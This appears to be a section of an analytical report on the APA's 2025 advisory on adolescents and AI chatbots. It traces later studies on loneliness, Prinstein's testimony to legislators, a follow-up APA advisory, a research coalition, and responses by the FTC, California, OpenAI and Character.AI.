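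The largest survey came in November 2026. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with an AI companion must have had a human friend as well. For the majority, then, chatbots do not seem to be simply replacing friends. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this is the same kind of link that the APA already had in 2025, now in a much bigger sample.

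### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Two studies from 2026 go further than a single survey can, though neither was a study of minors. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), in the journal Psychological Science, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The researchers also tracked major events in the participants' lives, because a divorce or a move could lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. On whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely, The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports "a pretty clear no", and its headline says that it makes them lonelier. The study's design is much stronger than a cross-sectional one, but it still cannot rule out every other cause, because the participants chose how much to use AI.

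Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by running an experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was modest (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03) and persisted two weeks after they had gone back to AI. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which may have affected their answers about loneliness.

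This is the best evidence so far for the step about lost time in Prinstein's argument. Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of the participants, so few can have been giving up an artificial friend. Some explained that without AI they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given it. If teenagers behave the same way, a girl who asks a chatbot to explain her maths homework may be missing a conversation with a classmate, even if she never tells it anything personal. The panel's safeguards for simulated relationships would do little about that, and the panel had encouraged the use of AI in learning.

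## How the advisory was received and used, June 2025 to December 2026

### The first weeks

National Public Radio (NPR) covered the advisory on 4 June 2025, the day after its release. Its reporter, Chatterjee, interviewed only Prinstein, who said that AI can help a student start a project. Most of the broadcast dealt with risks, such as bots that interfere with real friendships, bullies who generate cruel images, and reports of bots driving children to violence or suicidal behaviour. Prinstein said that schools were only just beginning to recognise the harms of social media, and that there was still time to avoid "playing catch-up again" with AI. The broadcast did not mention the sale of teenagers' data or how few studies of teenagers and chatbots existed.

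EducationHQ, an Australian news site for teachers, gave a fuller list that included privacy and AI literacy, and explained that the protective default settings should cover privacy, content and limits on interaction. Much of the article matches the UNC School of Education's notice almost word for word, presumably because both drew on an APA press release. EducationHQ called the advisory a "study", which it was not, and linked it to local news about an AI training programme for Australian teachers, developed with Microsoft.

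Neither outlet quoted a critic of the advisory or a reply from a technology company. Writers who discussed it at more length were mostly sympathetic. Kaminske's doubts were about AI in the classroom, and she welcomed the advisory for not judging AI simply good or bad. She also noticed how much of it repeated the APA's advice on social media.

Writers for parents had to turn recommendations for companies into steps a family could take. The panel had asked for AI products built differently for adolescents. Gallagher, writing for the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, advised parents to contact technology companies and policymakers and to ask their child's school which AI platforms it would use. This is reasonable advice for her readers, but a parent has very little influence over a chatbot's default settings, and readers could not tell from the coverage whether any company intended to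 change them.

### From advice to demands for law

On 16 September 2025, Prinstein testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He used the advisory as the scientific basis for a list of proposed laws, and he stated some of its advice more strongly than the advisory had.

The clearest change concerns the second recommendation. Kaminske gives its heading as "AI for adults should differ from AI for adolescents". Prinstein told the senators that the advisory's central message was "unequivocal", and that AI systems designed for adults are "fundamentally inappropriate for youth" and require specific safeguards. Prinstein's claim is stronger, because AI for adults could need changes to suit adolescents without being fundamentally inappropriate for them.

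Prinstein may have meant only that general chatbots need safeguards before young people use them, which is close to what the panel wrote. If he meant that young people should not use adult products at all, his claim conflicts with the advisory's third recommendation. It encourages students to brainstorm and organise their work with AI, and in 2025 the tools they had for this were mostly general chatbots. The claim is also odd for the oldest people in the APA's age range, since a 24-year-old is an adult.

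Other recommendations changed mainly in who would have to act, and whether they would have a choice:

| Subject | The advisory, June 2025 | Prinstein's requests to Congress, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers should test rigorously | Require independent testing before release for any system that young people may use |
| Default settings | Companies should choose settings that suit the user's age | Require the most protective privacy settings and limits on manipulative design |
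| False expertise | Developers should add disclaimers to health answers, and adults should explain what bots are for | Ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals or inventing credentials |
| Likeness | Platforms should restrict misuse, and adults should discuss it with teenagers | Create a federal right to sue over deepfakes made without consent |
| Research | Funders should support long-term studies, with better access to data | Provide sustained federal money for scientists without conflicts of interest, and access to company data |

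The evidence had hardly changed in three months, but the recommendations were now meant to inform law rather than voluntary action. Voluntary advice can leave the details to a company's judgment, while a law has to specify who must do what. Prinstein's version is better on testing, at least, because a developer that tests its own chatbot has an obvious reason to find it safe.

The proposed ban on posing as a licensed professional might still let a chatbot call itself a therapist, provided it claimed no licence. Prinstein testified that most states restrict titles such as "psychologist" and "licensed professional counselor", but that anyone may call themselves a "therapist", and that most adolescents do not know the difference.

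He also went well beyond the advisory's subject, raising concerns that may be justified but did not come from the panel on adolescents. He asked Congress to open training data to independent audits and to keep a qualified human involved when AI is used in health care or the justice system. He devoted a long passage to AI toys for children under seven, who are too young for the advisory. He asked the senators to imagine a teddy bear that knows a toddler's name and keeps up the relationship as long as the parents pay for the subscription.

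*Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein* (Prinstein, 2025), his written answers to senators' further questions after the hearing, describes how researchers might study chatbots without violating privacy. With users' full consent, they would link anonymised records of AI use to surveys or health records to study long-term effects on mental health, school results and social life. This partly reconciles the advisory's calls for privacy and for open data, though it depends on informed consent, which Prinstein had said most adolescents cannot give. Parents could consent for minors, but the study would then miss teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents, and those may be the ones researchers most need to reach.

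### The November 2025 advisory on mental health

In November the APA published a second advisory on AI, about people of all ages who use software for mental health support. The *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers general chatbots, wellness apps that use generative AI, and wellness apps without AI, such as symptom trackers. It leaves out tools for clinicians and treatments that regulators have approved.

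Its first recommendation is that nobody should rely on these products for psychotherapy, though they may be useful alongside professional treatment. The APA acknowledged preliminary studies in which apps made for mental health were associated with less stress, loneliness and depression. Those studies did not include general chatbots, and even the specialised apps lacked large, high-quality trials.

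The November advisory improves on the June one. It deals with products according to how people use them, whereas the regulations the panel wanted in June were for systems "designed for adolescents". The APA now asked policymakers to address the gap between what companies say a product is for and how the public uses it. It also asked for a law against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, which added Prinstein's earlier request to Congress to the APA's published advice.

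The third improvement is more concrete design advice, which engineers can implement. To reduce emotional dependence, the APA says developers should prompt users to take breaks, make the chatbot seem less human, and limit its memory so that it does not give the illusion of a continuous relationship. Limiting memory may make users less attached, but it also worsens another problem the APA complains about, that chatbots do not understand a user's history, which a clinician would need to know. A chatbot that forgets everything overnight will have no record that a girl mentioned hurting herself the day before.

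The APA was also more open about why some young people might want a chatbot. A chatbot may be the only private outlet for those with unsafe homes or no trusted adult. The advisory still asks parents to watch for warning signs, such as withdrawal from other people or talk of an AI friend, and asks clinicians to raise the subject with patients.

The Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to protect the mental health of teenagers and young adults, welcomed the advisory but went further. Its *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* called AI companions "too risky for minors", whereas the APA had asked for safer design. The foundation wanted reminders within the conversation and objected to chatbots that suggest they will be disappointed if the user leaves. It also wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, because some proposals at the time would have limited states'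 power to protect young people. The foundation advises technology companies on safety and campaigns for new policies, so it was not a detached observer.

### Kansas, and second thoughts about schoolwork

Prinstein next addressed education committees of the Kansas House, in *Protecting Our Children Online* (Prinstein, 2025). The document is dated 5 February 2025 but refers to his Senate testimony of September 2025, so he must have submitted it in February 2026. He told the committees that very few regulations or guardrails had appeared in the previous two years.

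Most of this testimony is about social media and phones in schools, with AI added to arguments he had made before. He described research in which "likes" activated the brain's reward regions, then suggested that a chatbot's flattery "likely" activates the same circuitry. He also cited trials, which he called imperfect, in which young people randomly assigned to stop using social media ended up in better mental health than those who kept using it. Those trials concern social media, and a chatbot that flatters one user in private differs in many ways from a feed where classmates compare themselves with each other.

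His proposals for AI companies were more practical than they had been in June 2025. He proposed that companies acknowledge the known effects of their products, plan how to reduce the harm, and check whether the plan worked. Independent auditors would assess the risks, and regulators would act against platforms that failed. This at least outlined the enforcement that the panel had left out. Audits can also catch problems that pre-release testing would miss, such as dependence that takes months to develop.

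In 2026 the APA also returned to learning, the subject on which the June 2025 advisory had been most hopeful. A new expert group, including the psychologist Dan Willingham, wrote a report on children, adolescents and educational technology. According to *A new APA report on technology in education* (Pedro, 2026), the report defines learning as what students can still understand and use later, without the tool. Generative AI can improve a student's answers without producing learning in this sense, and the student may then do worse on a similar task alone.

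The report therefore advises teachers not to let AI supply the first idea, answer or draft. Students should first try the work themselves, then use AI to compare, improve or get feedback. This is a change of emphasis. In June 2025 the panel had listed brainstorming and summarising among the benefits of AI, and Prinstein had recommended AI on the radio as a way to start a project. The newer advice fits better with Kaminske's objection to having AI summarise a student's notes. It is also easier for teachers to follow, because it specifies when in an assignment students should use AI.

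The 2026 report gives more weight to what screen time replaces, such as sleep or social contact, than to the number of hours. This is a more careful version of Prinstein's claim that every hour with a chatbot is an hour not spent practising friendship.

### The research coalition

The panel's final recommendation had been to fund research, and Prinstein helped to organise some, though mainly through his university. In February 2026, Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, announced the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, founded by the psychologist Zak Stein (Fairplay, 2026). Its supporters included Prinstein, the University of North Carolina and the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the technology industry. Fairplay did not name the APA among them.

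By October the group had dropped "Harms" from its name. It held its first conference at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes the participants as psychologists and civil society leaders, and Chatterjee's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026) also mentions lawyers and parents. The APA and the National Institutes of Health sent representatives, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Megan Garcia, whose lawsuit had helped bring chatbots to the APA's attention, spoke at the conference.

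The participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- identity and the control of emotions
- overreliance and dependence
- knowledge and information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

They also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they would keep updating. Policy, legal and public health organisations promised to work with psychologists on safety tests. These plans resemble what the advisory had asked for, particularly the cooperation between fields, but plans alone do not meet its call for longitudinal studies.

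Prinstein had already surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one state. He told NPR that two to four children in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child, which would be 8% to 16% of a class of 25. The survey can't show whether these children had trouble with their classmates before they started using chatbots.

The coalition's closeness to campaigners is both a strength and a weakness. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event, declared a "public health emergency", and the coalition describes its own literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Campaigners can bring money and public attention to a neglected subject. However, a group that starts with a concern about harm may look less hard for benefits, which the June panel had also expected to find. At its launch, the coalition invited adults to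 submit accounts of changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged use of AI. Such accounts can suggest what to study, but they cannot show how common the harm is, because people who noticed nothing have little reason to write. Limiting the invitation to adults also meant that the coalition could not collect accounts directly from anyone under 18.

### What regulators, states and companies did

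On 11 September 2025, five days before Prinstein's Senate testimony, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The companies included Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. The previous winter, the APA had urged the agency to investigate chatbots. The FTC's orders were meant to gather information and do not in themselves lead to penalties, but they let the agency obtain internal documents that outside psychologists could not.

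California went further in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI and repeat this at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break. The panel had asked only for regular reminders. Three hours is a long interval, and a 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot for two hours would stop before the first repeat. These duties also depend on what the operator knows, so a child who lies about her age may never see the reminders.

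Senators Josh Hawley, who had chaired the September hearing, and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in late October. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages, neither of which the APA's panel had recommended.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of September 2025. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, switch off its memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. These controls match the advisory's recommendation for adjustable settings, but they help only families who set them up. In January 2026 the company began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour and to apply teenage settings to those who seemed to be under 18. Adults wrongly classified as minors can verify their age. This protection does not depend on a parent, but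 it requires behavioural profiling, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's advice on privacy.

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then. This went further than the panel, which had wanted companies to make such conversations safer for adolescents.

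The timing gives little reason to credit the advisory with these changes. Lawmakers had introduced the California bill in January 2025, four months before the APA published its recommendations. OpenAI promised parental controls in early September, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Character.AI was already facing lawsuits and cited questions from regulators when it announced its new limits. The APA's age range also had no visible effect, since California's protections for minors, OpenAI's teenage settings and Character.AI's restriction all end at 18, while the APA had asked for protection up to about 25.
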